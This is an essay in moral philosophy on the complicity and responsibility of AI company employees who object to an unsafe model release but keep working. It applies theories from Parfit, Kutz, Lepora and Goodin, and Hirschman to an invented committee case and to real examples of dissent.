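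The claim that the objector could not have changed the outcome is often false. A replacement might have been less skilled or taken months to find, and the delay might have given the company time to improve the safeguards. Glover also describes effects that spiral, as when a political party loses votes because it has already lost so many. Similarly, a researcher who refuses may make it easier for the next one to refuse.

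It is harder to answer someone who says that her replacement would have been worse. Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he turns the job down, it will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research more eagerly. On a view that counts only consequences, George should take the job. Williams thought that this view ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we do, as opposed to what other people do, and treats George's deepest convictions as just one more item in the calculation.

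Even if George should take the job, his argument does not excuse everyone who uses it. He would do some good by being a less eager weapons researcher than his rival. An AI researcher who works as hard as her replacement would, and never raises a concern, does no similar good. Chloe objected in writing, so she can say that a replacement might have kept quiet. She can also consistently say that she was easy to replace as a researcher but unusual as a critic. Whether her criticism justified her contribution to the model then depends on what the criticism achieved.

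Suppose instead that her replacement would have done the same work and raised the same objections. Braham and van Hees have a good reply. Two snipers shoot the same man at the same moment, and the second was going to shoot whatever the first did. The first sniper could not have saved the victim, but he could have avoided being one of his killers, and they think this is enough to make him responsible. A ready substitute affects how much good refusing would do, but it does not mean that the person who did the work contributed nothing.

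Chockler and Halpern reach a similar conclusion about Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so she is the only cause. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2, because Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. If ten people instead of Billy had thrown just after her, it would have been 1/11. A company could therefore reduce each researcher's degree of responsibility by keeping a long list of qualified applicants, which is one more reason not to confuse the degree with blame.

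The snipers meant to kill, whereas Chloe may have thought she was building a useful tool and not have foreseen that it would be released with weak safeguards.

### Judging people by what they do together

Parfit (1984) offers another way to criticise people whose individual acts change nothing. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, but together they cause severe pain. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts wrongly, even if none of them alone harms anyone, because each knows that enough others are doing the same to make the victims suffer.

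The five who voted yes might be in the same position, since together they approved the release although none of their individual votes was needed. To apply Parfit's view to them, however, we need a way to decide who belongs to the group. The philosopher Björn Petersson asks what puts an act in the harmful set, if it isn't how much the act contributes. This is difficult to answer for the committee because any two of the five could have prevented the release by changing their votes, but Ana and Ben could also have prevented it by staying away. If we blame any group of people who could together have prevented a harm, we have to blame the two objectors as well.

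Parfit later changed his mind. In a rough draft titled *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that the mistake had been his and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He held that only individuals can deserve blame, and that in assigning it we should ask what each person had reason to believe when they acted. On his account, a consequentialist ought in practice to do whatever has the best expected results.

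His later view handles the vote better. When the members cast their ballots, none of them knew the result would be five to two. A member who saw a one-in-five chance of casting the deciding vote took the same chance of being the person who let the release through. Her vote turned out to be unnecessary, but that was luck and does little to excuse her. The later view also distinguishes her from Ana, who could expect to make the release less likely by attending and arguing.

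Making responsibility depend on whether a member thinks her vote could affect the result has an awkward consequence when committee members vote aloud in turn. The last of the five supporters would know that the four yes votes before hers had already settled the result. It is hard to believe that she is less responsible because of where she sat. Here the NESS test seems to give a better answer, because the committee counts all five votes together and hers belongs to several sufficient sets of four. She also chose to support the release, which raises a question about complicity, namely whether people can be responsible for taking part even when they have no effect.

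### The duty to join forces

A person can't have a duty to do something alone if she is unable to do it alone. But Hindriks (2019), in *The Duty to Join Forces*, argues that when several people could prevent a harm together, each often has a duty to approach the others, convince them to contribute and then act with them in a coordinated way. On this view, it is not a complete defence for Ana to say that she could not have stopped the release alone, because she and Ben could have stopped it together, at least for that day.

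It doesn't follow that Ana and Ben should have walked out. Majority rule means little if any two members of a seven-person committee can block a decision by leaving, and walking out may break the duty of fair play to the other five. The company could also have called another meeting. A walkout would have been easier to justify if Ana and Ben had known that managers had softened the warning and the committee had refused to look at the original, but they didn't know.

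A better way to join forces would have been to try together to persuade two of the five supporters to change their votes. They could also have looked for help outside the committee. Dev, the evaluator who wrote the warning, knew its original wording but had no vote, while Ana had a vote but had not seen the original. If one of them had approached the other, the committee might have voted on better evidence. If Dev knew that managers had changed his text, he had more reason to approach Ana than she had to approach him, since she had no particular reason to suspect a change.

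This duty has limits. In Hindriks's *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, a person has to contribute only if she has a good enough prospect of helping to bring about the outcome and can increase its probability to an appropriate extent. Ana did not have to spend months lobbying colleagues who had plainly made up their minds. But she would usually have to make at least one serious attempt, because she couldn't know their minds were made up without talking to them.

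Acting together also weakens the excuse that someone else would have done the work. A company can replace one researcher, but it would struggle to replace most of a training team in the same month. OpenAI's staff had this collective power when they helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023. The employees at OpenAI and Anthropic who reportedly think their companies' strongest internal models are unsafe to release may each be easy to replace or ignore. If there are as many of them as Axios reported, they might have considerable influence together, and on Hindriks's view they have reason to find out who agrees with them.

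### Can responsibility disappear altogether?

It can matter if responsibility is defined strictly enough. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count a person as responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. They imagine a dean who can decide a matter himself or leave it to a committee of three staff members, who vote by secret ballot. No committee member could guarantee either result, so none is responsible. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because he could have settled the matter himself.

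They prove that, when people know what others have already done, a procedure for yes-or-no decisions always leaves somebody responsible in this sense if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, however the process unfolds, one person could at some point have decided the matter either way. If the chief executive could have decided on the release herself but passed it to the committee, she is responsible on this definition and the five are not.

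The reminder to look for whoever delegated the decision is useful, but it is a bad reason to clear the five. Naumov and Tao's definition is even more lenient than the simple test of making a difference. Even if the vote had been four to three, none of the four could have guaranteed beforehand that the release would fail, so they would not be responsible under the definition either. If the committee had needed unanimity, each member could have stopped the release, so all of them would be responsible for approving it.

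Braham and van Hees set a weaker condition for responsibility. A person who contributed to an outcome can be responsible for it even if she could not have prevented it, as long as she had a reasonable way to make her own contribution less likely. They call an outcome for which nobody is responsible a responsibility void, and argue that voids are unlikely in committees. There is no void in the hospital case, because each of the five contributed and could have voted no.

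They do allow for a void when everyone involved has a justified but false belief. If managers had removed the warning completely and the five had every reason to think the model was harmless, the five might not be responsible for exposing the patients to danger, but the managers would be. A void would require everyone who handled the evidence, including the managers, to have made an honest and reasonable mistake.

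Braham and van Hees prove that, for decisions with at least three possible outcomes, such as releasing, delaying or cancelling a model, only a procedure with a dictator can guarantee both that someone is always responsible and that everyone responsible is responsible for the same things. A procedure that rules out voids without a dictator may therefore leave different people responsible for different features of the outcome. The managers may be responsible for what the committee didn't know, the five for approving the release, and Chloe for some of what the model could do. The hospitals would then have to work out how these responsibilities compare, and anyone who wanted to avoid blame could dispute the comparison.

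## Is an objector who keeps working complicit?

Ben, the safety executive, voted against the release and then ran the launch. Chloe, the researcher, trained the model, objected in writing and kept working. Both helped to cause the attacks on the hospitals, but so did the company's electricity supplier. Taking part in something they thought was wrong seems to count against Ben and Chloe in particular. This kind of responsibility is called complicity. Philosophers disagree about whether it depends on what people intend, what they know, what they cause or what their jobs commit them to.

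### Taking part on purpose

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz bases complicity on intention. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* sets out the Complicity Principle from Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000). A person who intentionally takes part in a wrong that others do is accountable for what the others do and for what they all do together, "independently of the actual difference" she makes. Kutz uses "accountable" to mean something closer to blameworthy than to having to explain a decision. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. The raid was so large that no single airman's bombs made a difference to the destruction, but Kutz holds each airman accountable for the raid.

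The principle requires a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in what a group does together. If one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, each intends to do their part in the picnic, and each can say afterwards that "we had a picnic".

People often intend things they don't want. Ben didn't want the release, but he intended to do his part in it, because running the launch meant planning for the model to become public on a certain day and fixing whatever got in the way. Ana, the director who also voted no, had no such intention, because all she did about the release was try to prevent it.

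Kutz considers the reply that someone was only doing a job. He imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them go into land mines. The engineer may have doubts about what the company does, but Kutz thinks his constant work with it is enough to give him a participatory intention. The engineer is less involved than the vice-president in charge of selling the mines, who directs the project, while the engineer only intends to do his job within it. Ben falls between the two, because he directed the launch but other people decided to launch.

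Chloe more closely resembles Miriam, another of Kutz's characters. Miriam leans towards pacifism but does US Defense Department-funded research in a university laboratory on technology that the military will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Similarly, Chloe can't excuse herself by saying that she only trains models, because the company trains them to use and sell them. But she could have intended her part in building a product without intending any part in releasing it with weak safeguards, if nobody had proposed such a release when she did the work.

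Suppose Chloe now starts work on the company's next model. This can't make her complicit in the first release, which is over. But if the company releases the next model with weak safeguards too, her defence will be worse than it was the first time, because she knew how the company treated the last warning. Her managers may also have learned that they can overrule her without losing her.

Kutz's principle seems to hold people accountable for too much when other participants act on their own initiative. In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith imagines that Manu overhears his workmates planning a game of rugby in a park. To clear the pitch for them, he shouts at picnickers, kicks their plates and spits in their salad. As Lawford-Smith reads Kutz, the workmates are accountable for this because Manu did it for the sake of their game, which seems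 wrong. The principle would similarly make Ben accountable for the managers' softening of the warning by Dev, the evaluator, because they too were working towards the release, even though Ben knew nothing about it. The principle seems to need a limit, such as holding participants accountable only for what they could have foreseen.

### Knowing, and making a contribution

The principle can also be too lenient. Motorists together warm the climate, but warming it isn't a goal they share, so none of them intends to take part in it. One could amend the principle to cover anyone who knowingly contributes to a harm that many people produce together, whether or not they share a goal. Ben could then no longer defend himself by arguing about his intentions. But a canteen cook who feeds the engineers despite having read about the model's dangers might also count as complicit.

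Criminal lawyers have a similar disagreement. Some think an accomplice must have the purpose of making the crime succeed, as Judge Learned Hand held in an American case of 1938. Others think it is enough to know that one's help will enable the crime (Bazargan-Forward 2017, *Complicity*). If the release were a crime, Ben would have a good defence only under the first rule.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin side with those who require only knowledge. They argue that Kutz conflates participating in a project with contributing to it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. For them, a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrong and knows, or could and should have known, both that she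 is contributing and that the act is wrong. This standard is easy to meet, and meeting it means only that she has to justify her contribution, which she may be able to do.

Unlike Kutz, they require an act that at least might help cause the wrong. *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (Mellema 2016) also requires a contributing act. Kutz admits that accomplices' liability is puzzling if doing wrong means making a difference, since the wrong would often have happened without them. But the NESS test shows that an act can contribute to an outcome that would have happened anyway, so the example of the airmen over Dresden is a weaker argument against requiring a contribution than it first appears.

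Bazargan-Forward goes further, arguing that most of what we call complicity is ordinary responsibility for causing harm. In his example, someone who wants an enemy dead could either ask a friend who is 60 per cent likely to kill the enemy, or build a machine that is 60 per cent likely to do so. If the enemy dies, that person is liable on the same basis in both cases, even though the friend made the final choice in the first.

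Bazargan-Forward allows for complicity without causation. Suppose a villain collects far more donations than he needs to hire an assassin. One donor's money may go unused, yet we still want to hold that donor liable for the murder. Bazargan-Forward's solution is that a person can be liable for what someone else does on her behalf if she authorised it. On this view, the five committee members who voted yes can be liable for the launch that Ben ran, because they authorised it. It doesn't make Ben liable for what they did, since he authorised nothing. The view also avoids the difficulty about Manu, because his workmates never asked him to clear the pitch.

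Ben plainly contributed, so it matters little in his case whether complicity requires a contribution. It would matter for a colleague of Chloe's who spent a year on a feature that the company dropped before the release. She is accountable for the release on Kutz's view, because she meant to do her part in it, but she may not be complicit at all on Lepora and Goodin's view. Lepora and Goodin's view seems better for deciding who should answer to the patients, though her willingness to help may still reflect badly on her.

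### What a job commits a person to

Pauer-Studer doubts that intentions are a reliable test of complicity, because people are good at describing their own favourably. Her main case is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the courts that the SS ran for its own members in Nazi Germany. Morgen investigated corruption and unauthorised killings in the concentration camps. He arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders that had not been officially ordered, and he persuaded a court to issue a warrant for Adolf Eichmann over stolen diamonds. He had no intention of taking part in the SS's worst crimes, and evidence of the mass murder of Jews deeply shocked him.

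Pauer-Studer thinks Morgen was complicit anyway. He presented himself as an ordinary judge pursuing justice, but he worked in a system that made justice impossible. Her general principle is that a professional role is defined by a standard. If an institution makes that standard impossible to meet, someone who works there can't coherently claim to fill the role, and so can't use it as a defence.

The principle applies to any profession, though no AI company is remotely like the SS. A safety executive's job is presumably to keep unsafe models from reaching the public. If Ben's company never lets a safety finding stop a release, he can't defend himself by pointing to his title. Losing one vote five to two doesn't prove that the company never does, but his defence would be stronger if safety findings had stopped some of its other releases. The softened warning is more worrying for Ben than the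 lost vote, because neither he nor the committee can do their jobs if managers routinely rewrite the evidence.

Pettit gives even protesting members a share of the group's responsibility, but Pauer-Studer doesn't think membership alone makes someone complicit. A member might stay to work against the organisation from inside, although she thinks staying can still compromise that person's integrity.

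Pauer-Studer's test helps expose bad defences, but it is less clear that incoherence is what makes somebody complicit. Morgen's most noticeable achievement was a trial that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, allowed because he wanted to deter camp commandants from corruption. Pauer-Studer denies that her argument rests on such consequences, but the fact that Morgen's work served the SS seems a more direct reason to call him complicit than the flaws in his picture of himself.

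Donohue (2021), in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*, explains why speaking up may not make up for what a person does next. She holds that we have duties to help others think properly about what to do, and that we can become complicit in their wrongs if we fail in those duties. Someone who nods along while her roommate describes a plan to cheat in an exam fails in this way. So does Betsy, who drives Adam to a bank he intends to rob, even if she has told him that robbery is wrong, because by driving him she acts as though the robbery were permissible.

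Ben resembles Betsy, since he objected and then behaved as though the launch were acceptable. But his colleagues knew how he had voted, and they might have taken his work on the launch as respect for the committee's decision, especially if he had told them so. So what his conduct expressed depends partly on what he said at the time. And driving a robber to a bank is surely wrong mainly because it helps him rob it, whatever it expresses.

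### A formula for blame

Lepora and Goodin think complicity comes in degrees. In their book, the blame for an act of complicity depends on four factors.

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Whether the person acted voluntarily, and whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing and that the main act was wrong |
| Badness | How bad the main wrong is |
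| Contribution | How essential her act was, how close it came to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether anyone could have reversed it, when she did it, and what part she had in making or following the plan |
| Shared purpose | How far her aims overlapped with the wrongdoer's, how strong they were and how much they guided what she did |

Badness is how wrong the act itself is, regardless of how much blame the main wrongdoer deserves. Suppose Jim shoots a woman because Sam has threatened to kill Jim's wife if he doesn't. Lepora and Goodin hold that Jim did the worse thing but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acted under duress.

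*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, writes the relation between the factors as an equation:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A person who bears no responsibility for an act is not to blame for it. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but not to blame for it.

The following numbers are invented to show how the equation works. Responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1, and badness from 0 to 10. Ben gets 0.9 for responsibility because he understood the danger, though his employer put some pressure on him.

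| | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.9 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | (0.9 × 10 × 0.4) + (0.9 × 0) = 3.6 |
| A member who voted yes | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | (1 × 10 × 0.5) + (1 × 3) = 8 |

Ben would have scored 6.3 if he had wanted the release as much as the member who voted yes. His opposition removes the 2.7 that comes from shared purpose, but he still scores 3.6 because he knew what he was doing and ran the launch.

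Ben's dissent can even count against him, because it proves that he understood the danger, while the member who voted yes had read only a softened warning. If the managers hid the danger so well that this member's responsibility was only 0.4, the member's blame would fall to (0.4 × 10 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 3), or 3.2, less than Ben's. But a member who avoided reading the evidence would gain little, because Lepora and Goodin also count what a person could and should have known.

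Including the yes-voter in the table assumes that the company is the wrongdoer, as List and Pettit would hold, and that its committee members are contributors. *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin's précis of their book, reserves "complicity" for contributions to someone else's wrong. People who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. The five who voted yes look like co-principals, since their votes were the decision, so the equation applies to them only under that assumption. Ben is more clearly a contributor because he went along with a plan others had made, though one could argue that whoever makes a model public is the person who releases it.

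The equation's results also depend on arbitrary scales, which better estimates wouldn't fix. If badness ran from 0 to 100, Ben would score 36 and the yes-voter 53. The yes-voter would then be less than one and a half times as blameworthy as Ben, instead of more than twice, though neither had acted differently.

Adding shared purpose as a separate term causes more problems. It adds the same amount of blame for sharing a wrongdoer's purpose whether the wrong is a petty fraud or a massacre. It would even add that amount for someone who contributed nothing, whom Lepora and Goodin wouldn't call complicit. And since Ben's shared purpose is zero, he scores no better than a colleague who didn't care about the release either way. Allowing negative values for people who opposed the wrong would distinguish the two, but a value of −4 would reduce Ben's blame to zero, wrongly implying that a strong enough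 objection entitled him to run the launch.

A single number also doesn't show what each person is to blame for. Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, distinguish the scope of a group member's blameworthiness from its degree. They argue that the scope grows with shared intentions, members' influence over one another and common knowledge. Ben may be to blame for less of what the company did than the five are, but still be seriously to blame for the launch.

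Lepora and Goodin offer their formula as an aid to making decisions, and it works better as a list of questions than as a calculation. A reviewer of *On Complicity and Compromise* in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs* called the framework "a bit clunky" but expected it to help people think through their predicament. Using it, Ben would ask how essential he was to the launch and whether he could reverse the launch, which are better questions than whether he had voted no.

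### When safety work helps a release go ahead

Safety researchers can be complicit in a less obvious way. Suppose a researcher at Ben's company thinks the company shouldn't release its next model, but builds a filter that blocks most requests for help with attacking hospitals. The filter makes a release safer, but it also gives the managers a reason to go ahead.

Whether she reduces the danger depends on what the managers would have done without the filter. Suppose the model, if released, has a 10 per cent chance of enabling a fatal attack without the filter and 4 per cent with it. If the company was going to release the model anyway, she lowers the danger from 10 per cent to 4. If it was waiting for a filter, she raises the danger from zero to 4. If she can't tell which, and the company is certain to release the model once the filter exists, the filter lowers the expected danger only if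 the chance of a release without it is above 40 per cent. These numbers are invented too, and they leave out whatever good the model would do.

A company that requires evidence of safety in effect needs work like hers before it can release a model. That is fine if the evidence has to be good. Her position is worse if the filter satisfies the company's rule without making the model safe enough, especially if she knows it.

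Defenders of harm reduction in drug policy face a similar objection. *An ethical defense of safer supply* describes an argument by Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino that needle exchanges and supervised injection sites don't make their staff complicit in drug use, at least if we define wrongdoing by the harm that results. They use Mellema's three kinds of complicity: enabling a harm by supplying a key ingredient, facilitating it by making it more likely, and condoning it. The researcher's filter isn't an ingredient of an attack, and she can avoid condoning the release by stating her objections to it. The main worry is that she facilitates harm, because a company may well wait for a filter before it releases a model, whereas people who inject drugs presumably don't wait for a needle exchange before they start.

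Lepora and Goodin discuss a much graver case, the camps for Rwandan refugees after the genocide of 1994. More than two million people had fled Rwanda. The forces that had carried out the genocide took control of the camps, used the refugees as human shields and diverted aid. Humanitarian organisations kept refugees alive, but they also supplied the men who were abusing them. Lepora and Goodin conclude that the organisations were complicit, but were sometimes right to be. They think that medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic was worth the support it gave the militias, but that in other cases the organisations should have refused.

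How they gave help also mattered. The UN refugee agency asked for lists of people who needed food, and militia leaders compiled them, which made it easy to divert supplies. Feeding people didn't require giving the militias that power. The researcher can likewise build the filter and still try to control how others use it. She can state in writing which attacks it fails to stop, and object if a manager cites her work as proof that the model is safe. If the company edits her findings as it edited Dev's, she has much less reason to think her work does more good than harm.

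### Excuses, lesser evils and moral taint

When Ben defends himself, he might mean that he wasn't responsible or that he did the right thing. Philosophers call the first defence an excuse and the second a justification.

Someone who excuses Ben accepts that the launch was wrong but denies that he is to blame, or fully to blame. Lepora and Goodin recognise necessity, coercion and ignorance as excuses. Ben can't plead ignorance because he had argued against the release. Losing a well-paid job is serious, but far less serious than the bank teller's situation, so pressure from his employer reduces his blame only a little. His position may also increase his blame, because safety was his special duty. Lepora and Goodin think that a lifeguard on duty who lets a swimmer drown is more to blame than other strong swimmers on the beach, because rescuing people is the lifeguard's special duty.

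Ben could try to justify running the launch as the lesser evil. Oskar Schindler consorted with Nazis and contributed to the German war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust, and the review of Lepora and Goodin's book treats him as the model of justified complicity. Ben might claim, far more modestly, that he limited the number of early users, watched for signs of attacks and prepared to withdraw the model quickly, when another executive would have done none of this. Like any argument about replacements, this one depends on what he actually did, so it fails if he ran the launch exactly as an enthusiast would have.

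Lepora and Goodin insist that contributing to a wrong is still contributing to it, even when the contribution is justified. They think it is more honest to admit this than to deny having done wrong because one's intentions were pure. Mellema is stricter and holds that acting as an accomplice is always blameworthy. That seems too harsh on a doctor who treats cholera patients in a camp run by killers. On Lepora and Goodin's view, the doctor should still keep looking for ways to help the patients without helping the killers. Ben should do the same at the next launch, even if he was right to run this one.

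A person can be connected to a wrong without being responsible for it. Mellema distinguishes accomplices who bear responsibility for the outcome from those who are only morally tainted, meaning stained by their connection to someone else's wrong. Elif, the engineer who resigned a week before the release, may be tainted in this way. If she had no reason to expect a reckless release when she wrote her code, she isn't to blame for the deaths, but the attackers still used a product she had helped build.

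The idea of taint is easy to abuse because an accusation that requires no evidence of fault is hard to answer. It would be unfair to refuse Elif a job because of taint. The idea makes more sense as a description of what she might reasonably ask of herself. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* argues that the airmen over Dresden had a permanent moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa did not, and that this connection called for regret, memory and self-scrutiny even if no single airman affected the number of deaths. Kutz also holds the airmen accountable, so their case involves more than taint. But regret and self-scrutiny don't depend on guilt, and neither does the agent-regret of Williams's lorry driver. Elif could likewise examine what she had helped to build and when she had begun to doubt it.

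## When must an objector refuse, resign or go public?

Dev, the evaluator who wrote the warning, had no vote, so he isn't to blame for how the committee voted. But if he saw the softened version a day before the meeting and told no one, he would be to blame for keeping quiet, though not for the decision. He could have sent the original to Ana, the director who opposed the release, in five minutes.

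A person is to blame for doing too little if she could have done something with a reasonable chance of helping, knew or should have known that she could, and had no good enough reason not to do it. Objecting counts in her favour, as one of the things she could do. But it can also entitle others to expect more of her, because it shows that she saw the danger.

### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided responses to a failing organisation into exit (leaving it) and voice (trying to change it). Loyalty, in his sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work. Managers may listen more carefully to a critic who might leave, but she loses that leverage once she has left.

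| Option | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record the objection | Preserves evidence of what people knew | Changes nothing unless somebody reads it |
| Escalate | Puts the evidence before someone who can stop the release | May have to pass through the people who caused the problem |
| Refuse the task | Ends the objector's own part in it and may cause a delay | The company can give the task to someone else |
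| Resign | Ends all further contribution and shows that the objector is serious | Gives up access to evidence, and any vote |
| Tell a regulator | Brings in someone with legal powers | The regulator may be unable to stop a lawful release |
| Tell the public | Puts pressure on the company from outside | Nobody can take it back, and the details may help attackers |

Refusing a task is a limited form of exit. Reporting concerns to a regulator or the public is a form of voice directed at outsiders, and an objector can do it before or after she resigns.

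Escalation can fail without the objector knowing. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders recalls the petition that the physicist Leo Szilárd organised in 1945, asking President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender before using atomic bombs. It went to James Byrnes to pass on, but Truman never received it. Something similar happened to Dev's warning. An objector who suspects that her warning isn't getting through could send her evidence to two people, one outside her own line of management, and ask each to confirm they have read it.

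What an objector ought to do depends heavily on her job. As a director, Ana can ask for documents that managers would rather not share. Delaware law, for example, gives directors a right to inspect company records for purposes reasonably related to their position. She can also ask the board to hire outside testers, or propose removing an executive who altered safety evidence. Asking for a document is much easier than removing a chief executive, and the OpenAI board's experience in 2023 suggests that such a removal may not last.

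Ben, the safety executive who voted no and then ran the launch, could have withheld his signature or declined the job. He could also have set a condition, such as that the committee read Dev's original first. Chloe, the researcher who trained the model, can't stop a release, but she can refuse to train the next model and can tell others what this one can do. Dev has the evidence, and he is the only one of the four who can say which sentences changed.

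It would therefore be a mistake to judge all four by whether they should have resigned, because their resignations would have had different effects. Dev's would have removed the only person who knew about the edit, while Ben's might have delayed the launch.

### How sure does an objector have to be?

The options also differ in how much harm they do if the objector is wrong. Let *b* be the harm an action would prevent if she is right about the danger, *h* the harm it would do if she is wrong, and *p* the probability that she is right. The action does more good than harm on average when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *h*/(*h* + *b*).

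Suppose a fatal attack would be 50 times as bad as a two-week delay to a safe model. Ana should ask for the delay if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 51 chance, about 2 per cent, that waiting would prevent an attack. But if going public would force the company to abandon a safe and useful model, a loss 25 times as bad as the delay, she would need to put the chance above one in three. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm to Ana herself. They help explain why an insider can be obliged to raise a doubt by email even when it is too weak to justify a leak.

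Reasonable disagreement should lower an objector's confidence. If five informed colleagues think the risk is acceptable, Ana has some reason to think she has overestimated it. In the invented case this reason is weak because the five were judging a diluted warning. She can find out how much they disagree with her by showing them the original warning. If they read it, still favoured the release and gave sensible reasons, she could accept defeat without resigning or going public.

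What an objector must do also depends on how much she would lose by doing it. Few people think someone must give up her livelihood for a tiny chance of preventing a harm that others are about to cause. Dev might lose his right to live in the country if he lost his job, while Ana may have other directorships and plenty of savings, so the same act can be optional for him and a duty for her. But the risk of a large loss excuses an objector only from acts that carry that risk. Dev's immigration status might excuse him from talking to a journalist, but it would hardly excuse him from telling Ben, his ally on the committee, that the text had changed.

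Wealth from the company complicates this excuse. An employee with a fortune in shares has more to lose by leaving than a junior colleague, but she can also afford to lose more. If she would still be rich after resigning, the size of her loss is a poor measure of the hardship it would cause.

### The case for staying

AI staff who object and stay often argue that they have more influence inside. They can press for safer training methods and be present when executives face a dangerous choice. Colleagues who make models more capable also hear about the risks from someone they know, not only from outside critics. Staying also lets objectors see and report test results that outsiders might never see.

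Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, saw internal objections succeed there. An early draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model at the "Critical" risk level, which covered dangers such as a new pathogen that could kill millions. A senior executive asked whether people might want to deploy such a model. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release models rated High or Critical unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted one.

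Saunders was still uneasy that the chief executive could overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and he felt that the leadership ignored his other proposals. He eventually resigned. The company formally kept the commitment, but many or all of the people who had spoken up for it in that discussion have also left.

An insider's replacement would sometimes be worse, but that alone does not justify staying. Franz Schlegelberger, who ran Nazi Germany's justice ministry for a time, said he had stayed because he feared a worse successor. The American tribunal that tried him at Nuremberg agreed that his successor was worse. According to Famous Trials, it also concluded that Schlegelberger "loathed the evil that he did", but it convicted him anyway. He had signed criminal orders, and because of his stature, he had lent the regime credibility by remaining in office.

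A respected safety researcher can also lend her employer credibility, though no AI company is comparable to that regime. A legislator may assume that the danger is under control because people who worry about it still work there. The researcher can reduce this effect by saying publicly that she would prefer all the companies to stop, if she believes that. Some AI staff do say so. Others reply that executives would then see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. That may be true, but it weakens the case for staying, because influence is worth less if it depends on hiding one's main opinion.

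Staying also usually means advancing the work. An Anthropic employee who makes models more capable has written that this work probably lowers the risk of human extinction but has about a 25 per cent chance of being a horrible mistake. This is a better defence than most, because the employee admits how bad the mistake would be and gives a figure that others can challenge. But a risk estimate alone does not settle what an objector should do, as the different choices of Hubinger and Coxon show.

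In early 2026, Google was negotiating to supply its models to the Pentagon for classified work. A research scientist at Google DeepMind feared that the military would use them in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance, and he tried nearly every way of objecting. By his own account, he posted in internal channels, collected about 250 colleagues' signatures, drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, and sent them to the head of the laboratory. Google signed in April without the binding limits he wanted, and he left. He concluded that being on the inside was worth little if people who shared his concerns could not win one binding condition on an issue this clear.

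One lost argument is limited evidence about what insiders can do, and he could not see what senior colleagues had achieved in private. But people who justify staying by citing their private influence eventually need some results to point to. Otherwise nobody, including them, can tell whether they have influence or only feel that they do.

Someone whose shares will be worth millions if she stays another year has a strong motive to believe that staying is good for the world, which makes her belief harder to trust. Her argument may still be right, but that motive is a reason to have someone with no shares check it. Saunders thinks that even people who have spent years making a technology safe find it hard to think critically about its dangers, so a colleague on the safety team may not be independent enough.

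### How organisations tame their critics

Listening to a dissenter can be a way of neutralising him. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968), who dealt with East Asia at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966, calls this the "domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, a senior State Department official, began to express doubts about the Vietnam War, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak at intervals as the war escalated. Thomson assumes that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt that they had given his side a full hearing.

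Thomson admits it worked on him too. His White House superior in effect called him "my favorite dove", and he enjoyed the sense of acceptance.

The doubters were also useful for public relations, because they knew how to talk to other doubters. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working days on tasks such as answering the war's critics and meeting delegations of Quakers and academics. His orders were to keep them away from the policymakers, most of whom had no doubts. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

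He thinks officials stayed quiet because of an "effectiveness trap". Their most valuable asset was a reputation for being effective, which they could lose by opposing the main policy too often. So they gave way on one issue to keep their influence for a later one, and could do the same when that one arrived. If they had resigned, they would have lost even a small chance of preventing something bad.

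Thomson was describing his own former colleagues from memory, and he can't show what would have happened without the tame dissenters. He accepts that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Still, his account suggests that Ben should worry if executives at his AI company thank him warmly for his objections, never change a release because of them, and then ask him to reassure journalists. If the company cites his presence on the committee as proof that it takes safety seriously, it is using his dissent to help justify the release.

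### Deciding in advance when to leave

Hirschman saw that the argument for staying can become stronger as an organisation gets worse. If the organisation can do great harm to everyone, a member may feel that she must stay to prevent the worst, and feel more needed as the worst gets closer. This is a particular danger at an AI company. An employee who stays because the models are risky will have even more reason to stay when they are riskier, so by this reasoning she may never have grounds to leave.

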